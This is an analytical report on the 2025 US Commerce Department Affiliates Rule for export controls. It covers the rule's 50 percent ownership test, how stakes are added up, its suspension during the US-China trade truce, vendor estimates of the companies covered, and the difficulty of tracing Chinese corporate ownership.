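# Industry and Compliance Reactions to the 2025 BIS Affiliates Rule

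## What the rule requires and why it is suspended

The Affiliates Rule is a US export-control regulation that extends the restrictions on blacklisted foreign parties to unlisted foreign companies that are at least half owned by those parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of commercial and dual-use goods, brought it into force on 29 September 2025. Before then, exporters mostly had to check whether a foreign customer's name was on a blacklist. The rule also requires them to know who owns the customer. BIS suspended the rule after six weeks as part of a trade deal with China, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

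### The lists and the earlier standard

The rule amends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Entity List, the best known of the EAR's blacklists, dates from 1997 and at first dealt only with nuclear proliferation. According to the rule's published text, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), the list now covers foreign parties that the government has reasonable cause to connect with activities against US national security or foreign policy, or that pose a significant risk of such activities. A committee of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, with Treasury joining where appropriate, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote.

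For some listed parties, exporters need a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. For others, exporters need a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, which covers more sensitive goods, and BIS decides case by case. The separate MEU List names military end users, and exporters need a licence to supply them with a specified set of items.

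Before September 2025, BIS applied these entries under its "legally distinct" standard. A listing covered the named company and any part of it in the same country that was not a separate legal entity, such as a branch trading under another name. A separately incorporated subsidiary fell outside the restrictions unless BIS listed it too. Some offices abroad also fell outside them. For example, BIS says exporters could supply the Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese company without an Entity List licence unless the office was also listed or there was information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company. The Affiliates Rule closed both gaps by making almost every listing apply worldwide.

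BIS adopted the rule to prevent diversion, since a listed firm could set up a new company and buy through it without the seller knowing who was behind the order. BIS would then have to find the new company and publish another rule to list it, and the owner could form a third company. Automatic coverage would spare the agency this "piecemeal regulatory activity". But the rule is much broader than the problem, because it treats a factory that a listed group has owned for twenty years the same as a shell the group formed last month to dodge its listing. An affiliate that thinks it poses no risk can ask the committee to exclude it, though the restriction applies in the meantime.

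### How the rule works

The threshold is ownership of 50 percent or more, so a 50-50 joint venture with a listed partner meets it, but control without that level of ownership does not. The committee can still list a company below the threshold, and BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. The rule covers affiliates of parties on the Entity List and the MEU List, and affiliates of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs), the parties under US Treasury sanctions, if the SDNs were designated under certain programmes. It excludes US companies with listed owners and subsidiaries of firms that merely operate from an address on the Entity List.

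The rule counts both direct and indirect stakes, and it adds together the stakes of several listed owners. In BIS's worked example, two listed companies, A and B, own 35 percent and 15 percent of Company C. Their stakes add up to exactly 50 percent, which makes Company C a covered affiliate, meaning an unlisted company that the rule restricts because of who owns it. Company C owns half of Company D, so Company D is covered too. Once a company reaches the 50 percent threshold, BIS counts it in full as a restricted owner of any company below it. If BIS instead multiplied the stakes down the chain, Companies A and B would have a combined interest of only 25 percent in Company D.

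When listed owners' stakes are aggregated, BIS applies the licence terms of the most restricted owner, whatever the size of that owner's stake. It calls this the rule of most restrictiveness. Suppose exports to Company A need a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, while exports to Company B need one only for items on the Commerce Control List, with case-by-case review. Company A's terms then apply to Company C, and would still apply if the holdings were reversed and Company A held only 15 percent. Likewise, a licence exception that is open to only one of several listed owners can't be used for exports to the company they own.

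Some Entity List entries also trigger a foreign direct product rule, which puts certain foreign-made goods under US control because their makers used US technology. That rule also applies to covered affiliates, and if an affiliate's owners have different designations, the criteria for both apply. A component made entirely outside the United States could therefore need a US licence to be shipped to a company that is not on any US list.

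Red Flag 29, a new entry in BIS's published set of warning signs, covers exporters who cannot determine the size of a listed owner's stake. An exporter who knows that a foreign party to the transaction has a listed owner must establish how large the stake is. If that proves impossible, the exporter must obtain a licence before shipping, as if the stake were 50 percent or more, unless an exception is available. The application must name the listed owners, describe the search and explain why it failed. If BIS then finds that the stake is under 50 percent, it returns the application and no licence is necessary. A known minority stake does not trigger the restrictions, but BIS regards a significant one, or an overlap between boards, as grounds for further checks.

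BIS stated that it can enforce the rule "on a strict liability basis", meaning that a shipment to a covered affiliate is a violation even if the exporter did not know about the listed owner. Knowledge affects only the penalty. Practitioners dispute how far strict liability extends, but BIS concluded that exporters have "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership of other parties". It also conceded that the Consolidated Screening List, the government's searchable compilation of restricted names, would no longer show every party for which an exporter needs an Entity List licence. BIS pointed companies to private data vendors for the rest.

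BIS expected little extra paperwork, about 245 more licence applications and 35 more exclusion requests a year. That forecast is hard to reconcile with vendors' counts of thousands of covered affiliates. It also includes only submissions to BIS, not the work of checking customers who turn out to have no listed owner.

To ease the transition, BIS let shipments already in transit on 29 September proceed if they arrived within a month, and it issued a Temporary General License with two parts. One allowed exports to covered affiliates in Country Groups A:5 and A:6, which are mostly US allies and partners. The other allowed exports to nearly any country, except embargoed ones, if the covered affiliate was a joint venture with an unlisted company headquartered in the United States or in one of those groups. The license did not cover subsidiaries in China without such a partner or affiliates of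 SDNs.

The published text gives two expiry dates for the licence. The summary of dates at the head of the document has 28 November 2025, while the explanatory sections and the regulatory text have 1 December. 1 December is the better answer because the regulatory text is the part that amends the EAR. Some summaries give 30 November, which matches neither. The suspension took effect before any of these dates.

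### How it differs from the Treasury rule

BIS took the 50 percent threshold from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions. Under OFAC's rule, a company counts as blocked if blocked parties together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. BIS adapted its guidelines from a 2014 OFAC document and argued that the new duty would be easier to meet than one with an unfamiliar threshold, because the private sector "should already be undertaking this analysis".

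The argument holds for a large American exporter with a sanctions team, but it is weaker elsewhere because the two regimes bind different people. OFAC's prohibitions mainly cover US persons, wherever they are, and transactions that take place in or pass through the United States. EAR obligations attach to the item, so they still apply when a German distributor resells an American-made instrument to a buyer in Vietnam, even though no American takes part. BIS described its controls on SDNs as a backstop for such transactions, which OFAC does not otherwise reach. A foreign distributor like this has probably had less reason than a US bank to build ownership screening.

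OFAC blocking freezes a company's property and bars US persons from practically all dealings with it, while the Affiliates Rule only imposes a licence requirement on items. But blocking is a single status, so a compliance officer who has found blocked owners with 50 percent between them can stop looking. Under the Affiliates Rule, the officer has to keep looking, because another listed owner with a small stake may carry stricter terms than those already found. Experience with OFAC helps compliance officers add up the stakes but gives them no practice in checking for stricter terms.

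### The suspension and the trade deal

BIS put the rule into effect immediately, without seeking comments first, and then accepted comments until 29 October 2025. By then the rule had become part of a larger dispute with China, which had controlled exports of certain rare earths since April. In October China greatly expanded those controls and added industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in South Korea. On 30 October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a pause in the Affiliates Rule, according to Fox's *BIS Imposes One-Year Suspension of the "Affiliates Rule"* (2025). The administration committed to the pause in the deal it announced on 1 November, according to the legal blog International Trade Insights (2025).

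China paused its October measures for a year and agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to US users and their suppliers. Squire Patton Boggs, in *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, interpreted this as effectively removing some controls that China had kept since 2023. Baker McKenzie, in *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*, tied the US suspension to "reciprocal concessions". The Bureau of Industry and Security did not mention China in its notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), and wrote only that it would continue to evaluate US security and foreign policy interests in these affiliates.

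That notice took effect on 10 November 2025. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explained to clients that all the changes to the EAR would lapse for a year and the legally distinct standard would apply again. The provisions would return on 10 November 2026 without any further decision. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, by the Skadden lawyers Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), stressed this automatic return and advised companies to spend the year closing gaps in what they knew about ownership. The drafting left some doubt about the details, since BIS had referred to amending instructions numbered as high as 29, which ArentFox Schiff, another law firm, pointed out was more than the 17 in the Affiliates Rule.

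BIS postponed the rule's return after the United States and China extended their trade truce. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the truce would continue to 10 January 2027, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). But BIS did not file the matching legal text, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), until 5 November, four days before the first suspension was due to end. For the six weeks in between, exporters had Bessent's announcement, but the regulation still provided for the rule's return. On 9 November China extended its pause on the October rare-earth controls to the same January date. It also extended its suspension of tariffs, port fees and measures against named American companies, which Ma (2026) presented alongside the American extension in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable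 entity list measures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

BIS received 29 public comments on the Affiliates Rule. In its 2026 notice, BIS said that it "did not consider" them and would do so in later rulemakings, and it had said the same a year earlier. Companies and trade groups had asked for a delay, but neither notice links the delay to their requests. Both times, the dates of the delay followed the truce with China.

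As of early December 2026, BIS had taken no further action on the rule. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disputes over export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Five days later, China extended to 27 January 2027 a separate pause on tighter curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States (International Business Times, 2026, *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline*). Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will take effect again when the stay lapses after 10 January.

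Some companies already have to trace ownership under a different rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires data centres, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to check whether persons in China or other countries of concern directly or indirectly own or control their customers.

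## How many companies the rule would cover

BIS published no list of covered affiliates with the rule. The available counts come from private firms that keep databases of corporate ownership. The most widely quoted count is above 20,000 for China alone, but it includes companies that no longer operate. No public count shows how many covered affiliates buy American goods.

### Counts from ownership databases

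WireScreen (2025), a data firm that tracks Chinese companies, published its count on 20 October 2025, using ownership records as of 18 October. It found more than 20,000 Chinese companies in which listed parties held at least 50 percent, alone or together. About 1,300 China-related parties were on the Entity List at the time, so WireScreen concluded that the rule increased the number of restricted companies more than fifteenfold.

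WireScreen's notes weaken that conclusion. The total includes "closed or revoked entities", presumably companies that have shut down or lost their registration and so can't order from an American supplier. WireScreen gave no separate figure for active companies. It also found that only about a third of Entity List companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold. If that share holds for the 1,300 Chinese listings, the rule would add active subsidiaries for only around 430 of them. The fifteenfold comparison is also uneven, because the 20,000 include affiliates of listed military end users and of some SDNs, while the 1,300 are Entity List parties only.

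WireScreen counted only Chinese companies, but Kharon (2025), a firm that researches sanctions and export-control risks, looked worldwide in June 2025, three months before BIS issued the rule. It found thousands of majority-owned subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions, compared with 3,396 parties then on the Entity List. Most of these subsidiaries were in China and Russia, but hundreds were in places that exporters usually treat as low-risk, such as the EU, Japan and Canada. Almost none had ever appeared on a government list.

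Kharon's June analysis covered only the Entity List, so it left out some owners that count under the final rule. It also included subsidiaries in the United States, which BIS later exempted. When Kharon repeated the finding in September, it no longer named the United States among the locations. Kharon did not publish an exact total, but it probably found no more than 20,000 companies, since otherwise it would have written "tens of thousands". If so, closed companies and the additional lists may account for much of WireScreen's figure.

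Two other vendors gave less detailed estimates. Exiger's *U.S. Government Adopts New 50% Ownership Rule for Export Controls* put the number at thousands of subsidiaries across dozens of countries. Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) gave "tens of thousands of unlisted entities" at the start and "thousands" at the end, without explaining the basis for either figure.

All four firms have a commercial interest in how many companies the rule would cover, because a larger total helps them sell access to their databases. WireScreen's *Understanding the BIS 50% Rule* advertises a service that detects ownership above the threshold, Kharon sells a similar mapping of subsidiaries, and Sayari's document ends by promoting the firm's screening module. Outsiders can't check the totals without access to the databases. That doesn't make the data wrong, and anyone can check an individual case against company registers.

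In July 2025, The Wire China, a news publication and WireScreen's sister company, used WireScreen's data to count the subsidiaries of two listed groups, the telecoms company Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. It found that the rule could affect more than 130 majority-owned subsidiaries between them. In the week BIS issued the rule, however, Berman and Chen wrote in the same publication that Huawei alone had 131 unrestricted subsidiaries that summer.

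Both figures can be right only if SMIC contributed very few subsidiaries. The July article describes at least five unlisted SMIC subsidiaries, which with Huawei's 131 would make 136, still "more than 130". But the later article may have mistakenly given the combined total as Huawei's. Until someone publishes the underlying list, "more than 130 for the two groups together" is the safer figure. Adding it to the July article's other numbers for Huawei (more than 140 subsidiaries already listed and over 120 located overseas) would count some companies twice.

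Even 131 Huawei companies would make up less than 1 percent of WireScreen's total of 20,000. Most of the total must therefore belong to groups much less familiar to American exporters.

The totals also depend on how indirect stakes are counted. The Wire China cites UNIC Capital, an investment firm that helps finance Chinese chipmaking. SMIC owns 49.5 percent of UNIC, just under the threshold. Another major shareholder is the chip company Tsinghua Unigroup, which is 12.6 percent owned by Wise Road Capital, a listed investment firm. The Wire China added Wise Road's share of Unigroup's stake to SMIC's and got 55.7 percent listed ownership. But in BIS's worked examples, restrictions pass down only through a company that is itself listed or at least half owned by listed parties. On this reading, Wise Road's stake in Unigroup is too small to count, and UNIC stays at 49.5 percent and outside the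 rule unless Unigroup has other listed owners.

### How the figures spread

WireScreen's headline number appeared elsewhere without its qualifications. On 19 October, the day before the press release, The Wire China reported that the Trump administration had just increased the Entity List "by more than 20,000 companies". In November the US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies that do business in China, told BIS that there were "more than 20,000 Chinese entities directly covered by the rule". The council called the number an estimate but did not mention that some of the companies had closed.

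The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC, 2025), an association of US businesses that trade and invest abroad, told BIS that estimates of the number of companies covered were "in the tens of thousands". It also cited unattributed estimates that the rule made the Entity List more than ten times longer. With about 3,400 parties on the list, a tenfold expansion would mean more than 30,000 companies. WireScreen's 20,000 is only about six times the number on the list, so the NFTC's figure could be right only if there were a great many affiliates in Russia and elsewhere. Or someone may have applied the ratio for China to the whole list.

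The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) gave a more careful estimate of "thousands – and possibly tens of thousands" of additional entities. It also gave the sizes of the lists whose affiliates the rule covers: more than 3,000 parties on the Entity List, 400 on the MEU List, and more than 13,000 SDNs under the 15 relevant sanctions programmes. The SDNs are by far the largest group, but they probably add less than their share of new restrictions, because US persons already had to avoid companies majority-owned by SDNs.

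Later in the same comment, the SIA warned that US companies might have to restrict exports to "potentially tens of thousands of customers around the world". This is a much stronger claim than the database figures, which count companies with a certain kind of owner. A company can be on WireScreen's list without ever having bought an American product.

The trade groups had reason to prefer a high number because it makes the rule look more burdensome. Supporters could use the same number to show how much the old standard had missed, so neither side had much to gain from subtracting the closed companies.

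### The forecast of licence applications

BIS's forecast of extra licence applications is tiny beside these counts. The NFTC understood it to be about 250 a year, while the official figure in the rule is 245. In the rule, BIS expected 170 more applications because of the Entity List changes, 30 because of the MEU List, 55 because of SDNs and five because of the foreign direct product rules. It then subtracted ten for the first year because of the Temporary General License, for a total of 250. Without the five foreign-product applications, the total is 245, which may explain the official figure, though BIS did not say so.

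BIS estimated that each application would take 29.4 minutes, so all 245 would take American industry about 120 hours a year. It did not show in the rule how it arrived at any of the component figures. When BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, it counted the pause as a saving of 245 applications, repeating its original forecast. It offered no new estimate when it extended the suspension a year later.

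245 applications would be about one for every 80 Chinese affiliates in WireScreen's total. Both numbers could be right, because an affiliate generates an application only if somebody wants to sell it an item that needs a licence. Closed companies don't buy anything, and many active ones have little use for American technology. For example, the count of covered affiliates would include two private schools, in Beijing and Shanghai, that are unlikely to order chipmaking equipment. They are unlisted subsidiaries of SMIC, which founded them for its employees' children.

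Exporters may also drop a customer instead of applying for a license, especially where BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Berman and Chen that the rule could have a substantial "chilling effect" beyond its legal reach. The number of applications would then understate the rule's cost, because it would leave out the sales that exporters gave up.

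The NFTC called the forecast "a substantial under-estimate", partly because ending the legally distinct standard brings many more companies under the licence requirement. That is true, but affiliates that buy nothing lead to no applications. The NFTC's argument about unknown ownership is better. Red Flag 29 requires a licence when an exporter can't establish the size of a listed owner's stake, so some applications will concern companies that are not covered affiliates. The number of such cases depends on how often ownership searches fail. The NFTC reported that companies using open-source tools had already been unable to confirm the ownership of potential customers.

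BIS gave no separate estimate for these applications, which are the most likely reason its forecast would prove too low. The SIA also expected a substantial increase and said its members already had licence applications worth billions of dollars awaiting a decision. Neither association offered a number. The rule was in force for only six weeks, and the temporary licence covered some of the trade, so even complete records from that period would be a poor guide to a normal year.

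### Cases of unlisted subsidiaries

Matt Axelrod, who formerly ran export enforcement at BIS, said in a Kharon webinar in May 2025 that the loophole the agency wanted to close had frustrated its enforcement staff. Kharon's case studies show that some listed companies created new subsidiaries after they were listed, and others already had unlisted ones.

One example is Shanghai Suochen, a publicly traded maker of engineering software. BIS added it and a direct subsidiary to the Entity List in September 2025 for developing software for customers in China's "military-industrial complex". Kharon then found two companies that were not on the list but that Suochen majority-owned through a wholly owned subsidiary. Suochen held 55 percent of Ningbo Masijie, which had bid in 2020 for a contract with the Chinese military's Naval Aviation University and in 2024 to supply a damage-control module, probably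 for a naval vessel. It also held 52 percent of Beijing Fudi Guangtong, which had supplied training equipment to the military in 2022 and had also supplied an institute that BIS had listed in 2018.

These two companies are strong examples of what the old standard missed, since their own customers are a concern regardless of who owns them. Both had been doing this work before BIS listed their parent, so they are not examples of evasion. BIS could also have listed them by name. The rule would apply equally to software companies in Britain and Hungary that belong to the same network, although Kharon reported no military customers for either.

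In an earlier study, Kharon looked at subsidiaries formed after their parent companies were listed. BIS listed the chip designer Shanghai Biren and more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries in October 2023. Two more subsidiaries, both registered to design integrated circuits, were formed after that listing and still faced no US restrictions a year and a half later. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers of language models, set up a wholly owned software company barely five weeks after its own listing, with paid-in capital of about $63 million. The Wire China also found two unlisted SMIC subsidiaries, with combined registered capital of $10.5 billion, that were formed after SMIC's listing in December 2020.

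The timing is suggestive, but fast-growing technology companies form subsidiaries for many reasons. A third large SMIC subsidiary, with $5 billion in capital, was formed a few days before the listing. SMIC may have anticipated the listing, or it may have been expanding anyway. Kharon wrote that Biren's new companies "could be positioned to help" the parent obtain American technology, but it did not report that they or Zhipu's had bought any.

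Sayari's main example is Harxon, a satellite communications company that sent Russian buyers more than 60 shipments of goods from a list of items that Western governments especially want to keep from Russia's military. Harxon's majority owner, Beijing BDStar, has been on the Entity List since May 2024 for its role in the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. The shipments date from 2022 onwards, so some may have preceded the listing. They show that Harxon is a risky customer, but because they went to Russia, they do not show that it passed American goods to BDStar, which is the kind of diversion BIS gave as its reason for the rule. Sayari's other example is an Ecuadorian cable maker that is 51 percent owned by the listed Chinese company Fiberhome. Sayari did not accuse the cable maker of wrongdoing.

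The cases prove that listed companies had unlisted subsidiaries in sensitive businesses, and that forming a new one took weeks. They can't show how common diversion is, because the vendors chose striking cases and did not report how many ordinary subsidiaries they had left out. An estimate would need a sample of covered affiliates and a record of what they bought and where the goods went. The SIA asked BIS to revise the rule on the basis of "specific diversion data" of this kind. BIS has investigators and non-public records that the vendors lack. It wrote in the rule that it had spent substantial effort on the tactics listed companies used to get around their listings and had frequently issued further rules to list their affiliates, but it gave no figure for how often goods had been diverted.

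## Why ownership is hard to trace

To apply the Affiliates Rule, an exporter needs to know who a customer's shareholders are, who owns those shareholders, and how large each stake is. Much of this information is hard to get in China, where many of the affected companies are. BIS and exporters also disagree about who should bear the risk when the information is missing.

### Tracing one sale

Suppose an American company wants to sell a measuring instrument to Company X, a Chinese manufacturer that is on no US list. The exporter first has to identify and check everyone who takes part in the sale, including X's purchasing agent and freight forwarder. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), BIS said in its FAQs that exporters need a licence if a covered affiliate acts in either role, even when the goods are going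 to someone else.

For each of these companies, the exporter looks up the shareholders and follows every chain of ownership upward. The restrictions extend only from a listed company to the companies it owns. Owning a listed company does not by itself make an unlisted parent or its other subsidiaries covered affiliates, though BIS advises caution with such parents.

The exporter then adds up the stakes. Suppose Company A, which is listed, owns 30 percent of X, and Company B, which is not, owns 25 percent. If a listed Company C owns half of B, B is a covered affiliate, so its whole 25 percent counts and X reaches 55 percent. If C owns only 40 percent of B, none of B's stake counts and X stays at 30 percent. An intermediate owner's stake counts either in full or not at all, which Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) compared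 to a "light switch".

At 55 percent, the exporter has to follow the strictest licence terms that apply to any of X's owners. If C's terms are the strictest, they apply to X even though C holds no shares in X directly. Cleary Gottlieb pointed out that even a negligible holding by certain Huawei companies could bring foreign-made goods for such a buyer under US export controls.

The examples from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leave one case unclear. Suppose A owns 50 percent of X, which makes X a covered affiliate, and C owns 40 percent of B. C's stake in B is too small to count towards the threshold. But in its worked example, BIS assumed that the company had "no direct or indirect ownership by other listed parties" with stricter terms. If C's stake counts as indirect ownership of X, the terms for C might still apply to X.

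An exporter applying for a licence must name the listed owners, give their percentages and explain how it calculated them. Under the rule, applicants should write "Affiliates rule" in one box of the form. But in its FAQs, BIS told them to write "50 percent ownership rule" in the same box, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. An exporter that concludes the rule does not cover a company makes no application, but would be wise to keep the same record as evidence of care in case BIS later disagrees.

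The exporter has to repeat the check before later shipments, because A may buy more shares or BIS may list B in the meantime. A company may also have noted years ago that a customer had a listed minority owner and rightly kept selling to it under the legally distinct standard. Cleary Gottlieb warned that such a record could now count as "knowledge" of a listed owner and require the company to investigate further before its next sale.

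### Two ways to add up the stakes

The US-China Business Council used almost the same figures in its comment to BIS and got a different answer. In its example, A owns 30 percent of X, B owns 25 percent, and a listed company owns half of B. The Council multiplied the stakes down the chain, which gave 12.5 percent through B and a total of 42.5 percent, so X fell below the threshold.

The text of the rule does not support that method, because B is restricted through its owner and so its 25 percent counts in full. The Council's example also starts by describing B as listed, and if B were listed, its 25 percent would count in full whoever owned it. X reaches 55 percent either way.

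Orrick's *BIS Expands End User Export Controls with 50% Rule* (2025) described the correct approach as "cascading ownership". In its example, as in BIS's own, a covered company owns at least half of another, whereas B owns only 25 percent of X. But Orrick's account of Red Flag 29, the duty to determine the size of a listed owner's stake, addresses smaller stakes like B's, because it adds together the holdings of listed parties and of companies restricted through their owners.

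BIS's FAQs support the same conclusion, though less directly. In Thompson Hine's summary, the rule reaches companies owned by listed parties "or by non-listed entities that meet the Affiliates Rule criteria". None of the law firms' summaries mentions an FAQ answer that calculates ownership through several tiers. The current FAQs don't contain one either, because BIS removed its answers on the rule when it suspended the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) cited answers 41 to 47, but BIS's *Entity List FAQs*, first published in 2016 and revised on 10 November 2025, now end at number 40.

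The last row of this table shows that multiplication is not always the more lenient method. B owns 25 percent of X in every row.

| A's stake in X | C's stake in B | BIS's method | Multiplying the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 30 + 25 = 55%, covered | 30 + 12.5 = 42.5%, not covered |
| 30% | 40% | 30 + 0 = 30%, not covered | 30 + 10 = 40%, not covered |
| 45% | 40% | 45 + 0 = 45%, not covered | 45 + 10 = 55%, covered |

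An exporter who multiplied the ownership percentages would ship illegally in the first case and turn away a lawful customer in the third. The Council's error is a small one in a long submission. It had asked BIS for a clear method and suggested OFAC's as a model, apparently without noticing that BIS had already adopted it. If a large association that specialises in trade with China can make this mistake, smaller exporters probably will too.

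### Gaps in Chinese ownership records

The arithmetic is easy once an exporter has the ownership percentages, but BIS acknowledged in the rule that the exporter may not have them, citing "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data in certain jurisdictions".

In China, local market regulators register companies, and a national website publishes the main entries. The entries usually list the current shareholders of a limited liability company. For an unlisted joint-stock company, they generally list only the founders, so later share sales may not appear. If an ownership chain passes through a holding company in, say, the British Virgin Islands, the Chinese records don't show who owns that holding company. Foreign users have also had trouble accessing the records, and in 2023 some Chinese commercial databases restricted access from abroad.

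Collecting ownership information can also carry legal risk. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data related to national security, a broad category. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients. An ordinary shareholder list is unlikely to be sensitive, but a search for military owners, whom BIS most wants exporters to find, might be.

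A Chinese state fund's stake counts under the rule only if the fund is listed or is restricted because of its own owners. According to the US-China Business Council, American companies often receive reports that a state fund or military university has a stake in a customer, and some of these reports are pure speculation. The Council feared that even a rumour could force an exporter to stop and investigate under Red Flag 29. It asked BIS to confirm that only credible evidence gives an exporter "reason to know" of a listed owner.

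The Council's most pressing example was Chinese civilian hospitals with military designations, which it argued might now count as affiliates of the People's Liberation Army or of defence universities. Suppliers often couldn't establish who owned these hospitals, so they held back shipments, and the Council reported delays to critical medical supplies. It didn't name any hospitals or say how many shipments were delayed.

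BIS refused to exempt hospitals. ArentFox Schiff reported that the agency's FAQs treat them like any other covered affiliate, though BIS had exempted hospitals belonging to India's Department of Atomic Energy from that department's Entity List entries. Still, the Council's account is broader than the rule, which covers a hospital owned by a military body only if that body is itself listed or restricted through its owners. A harder question, which a better database would not help an exporter answer, is what 50 percent ownership means for a public hospital that has no shares.

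### Screening tools and their cost

BIS expected private vendors to do much of the work of tracing ownership, but their products were not ready. Kelley Drye's *Decoding BIS's New 50 Percent Rule* cautioned that screening software might not find ownership red flags in every case where it needs to. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) wrote that no tool has complete ownership data.

The design of the rule caused some of the delay. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* suggested that vendors had not expected BIS to include military end users and SDNs, which may have slowed the release of their products. BIS adds together the stakes of owners on different lists. Suppose one owner on the Entity List has 30 percent of a company and another on the MEU List has 25 percent. A tool that checks each list separately would report two minority stakes and miss a covered affiliate. Existing OFAC software might not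 help, since OFAC generally combines only sanctions of the same type.

The US-China Business Council reported that vendors were charging "substantial six-figure fees" for ownership screening modules and that companies had to fall back on manual checks. It did not name the vendors or say whether the fees were annual. A small exporter might be quoted less, since the council's members include some of the largest American companies, but even a much lower fee could exceed the profit on a small exporter's sales to China. ArentFox Schiff hoped BIS would accept the results of an ordinary internet search from small exporters who could not determine a customer's ownership.

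Companies that pay for a tool may still get a wrong answer. The Council warned that different vendors might produce different lists of affiliates and asked BIS to publish an indicative list of its own. Vendors can disagree because they have different records or because they add up the same records differently. A difference in method can easily move a company across the threshold. For example, The Wire China's figure for the investment firm UNIC Capital included a stake that BIS's method appears to leave out.

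### Who bears the risk of a missed owner

Morrison Foerster agreed with BIS that exporters are strictly liable for unlicensed shipments to covered affiliates. Some controls in part 744 of the EAR apply only when the exporter knows of a prohibited use or user. The restrictions on affiliates come from the lists instead, so in the firm's view BIS can enforce them on a strict liability basis.

BIS used the phrase "strict liability" in its explanation of the rule and in its FAQs, but the US-China Business Council argued that neither could override the regulation. The Council pointed to General Prohibition Five, the EAR provision against "knowingly" exporting to a prohibited end user, which BIS had not changed. Red Flag 29 also applies only when an exporter has knowledge of a listed owner, though knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that there is one, and deliberate ignorance is no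 excuse. On the Council's reading, an exporter who makes reasonable enquiries and still misses the owner commits no violation.

BIS has the stronger argument, though not a conclusive one. The sentence that extends the Entity List to affiliates imposes a licence requirement without mentioning knowledge. The Council also conceded that BIS may in practice have enforced strict liability against exporters who failed to check the public lists. If the word "knowingly" did not protect them, it is hard to see why it should protect exporters who miss an affiliate. The Council answered that anyone can check a public list, while combined indirect stakes are often impossible to discover. That is a strong reason for BIS to change the rule, but a weaker reason to think it already requires knowledge. The rule was in force for six weeks, which was too short for an enforcement case to test either view.

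The dispute matters most for exporters who looked for a listed owner and found none. On either view, exporters who know of a listed owner must establish its stake or get a licence. Morrison Foerster noted that BIS may treat a decision to ship anyway as evidence of knowledge, which could increase the penalty. Troutman Pepper Locke asked whether BIS would pursue a company whose advanced screening tool had failed to flag the buyer, and doubted that full compliance would be feasible if it did. ArentFox Schiff complained that the FAQs did not specify how much checking BIS expects when nothing suggests a problem.

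The Council proposed a safe harbour for sales of non-sensitive items. An exporter would qualify if it had:

- official registry extracts for the buyer and its known parents
- a report from a reputable ownership-data vendor
- a statement from the buyer, under penalty of perjury, that restricted parties do not own 50 percent or more of it
- no evidence to the contrary.

The exporter could then rely on the result for 365 days unless credible information emerged that the ownership had changed.

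This would give honest exporters a clear standard, which the rule lacks, but it would do less against deliberate evasion. A front company would presumably sign the statement, and the United States would struggle to prosecute someone in China for perjury. The 365-day period would also leave a gap if a listed company quietly bought a customer just after the check. A newly formed subsidiary would not benefit from this gap, since it would need its own check before its first purchase.

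### Stakes below 50 percent

When C owns 40 percent of B in the worked example, the rule doesn't cover X, but a listed owner still holds 30 percent of it. BIS expects further checks where there is "significant minority ownership", but it gave no percentage for "significant". A 30 percent stake probably qualifies, while a 5 percent stake in a company with many small shareholders may not.

The exporter is supposed to make sure the goods are not really going to the listed owner. BIS also warned that the customer could be listed later. Without a threshold, each compliance department must set its own, and a cautious company may turn down customers that a competitor accepts.

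### Compliance during the suspension

Exporters still have reason to check ownership while the rule is suspended. In its current FAQs, BIS encourages exporters who know that a customer is an affiliate of a listed company to confirm that the customer is a separate legal entity, not a branch, and that the goods will not end up with the listed company. Fenwick told clients in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* that dealings with such affiliates remained red flags.

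Most law firms advised companies to keep preparing. Baker McKenzie recommended mapping ownership structures and predicted that BIS might list more companies individually while the rule was suspended. Freshfields suggested reviewing contracts, including customers' promises about their owners and end users. An article in the National Law Review said that long-term contracts to service industrial machinery could need licences once the suspension ends. The advice was reasonable because the rule would return automatically, though law firms also sell this kind of work.

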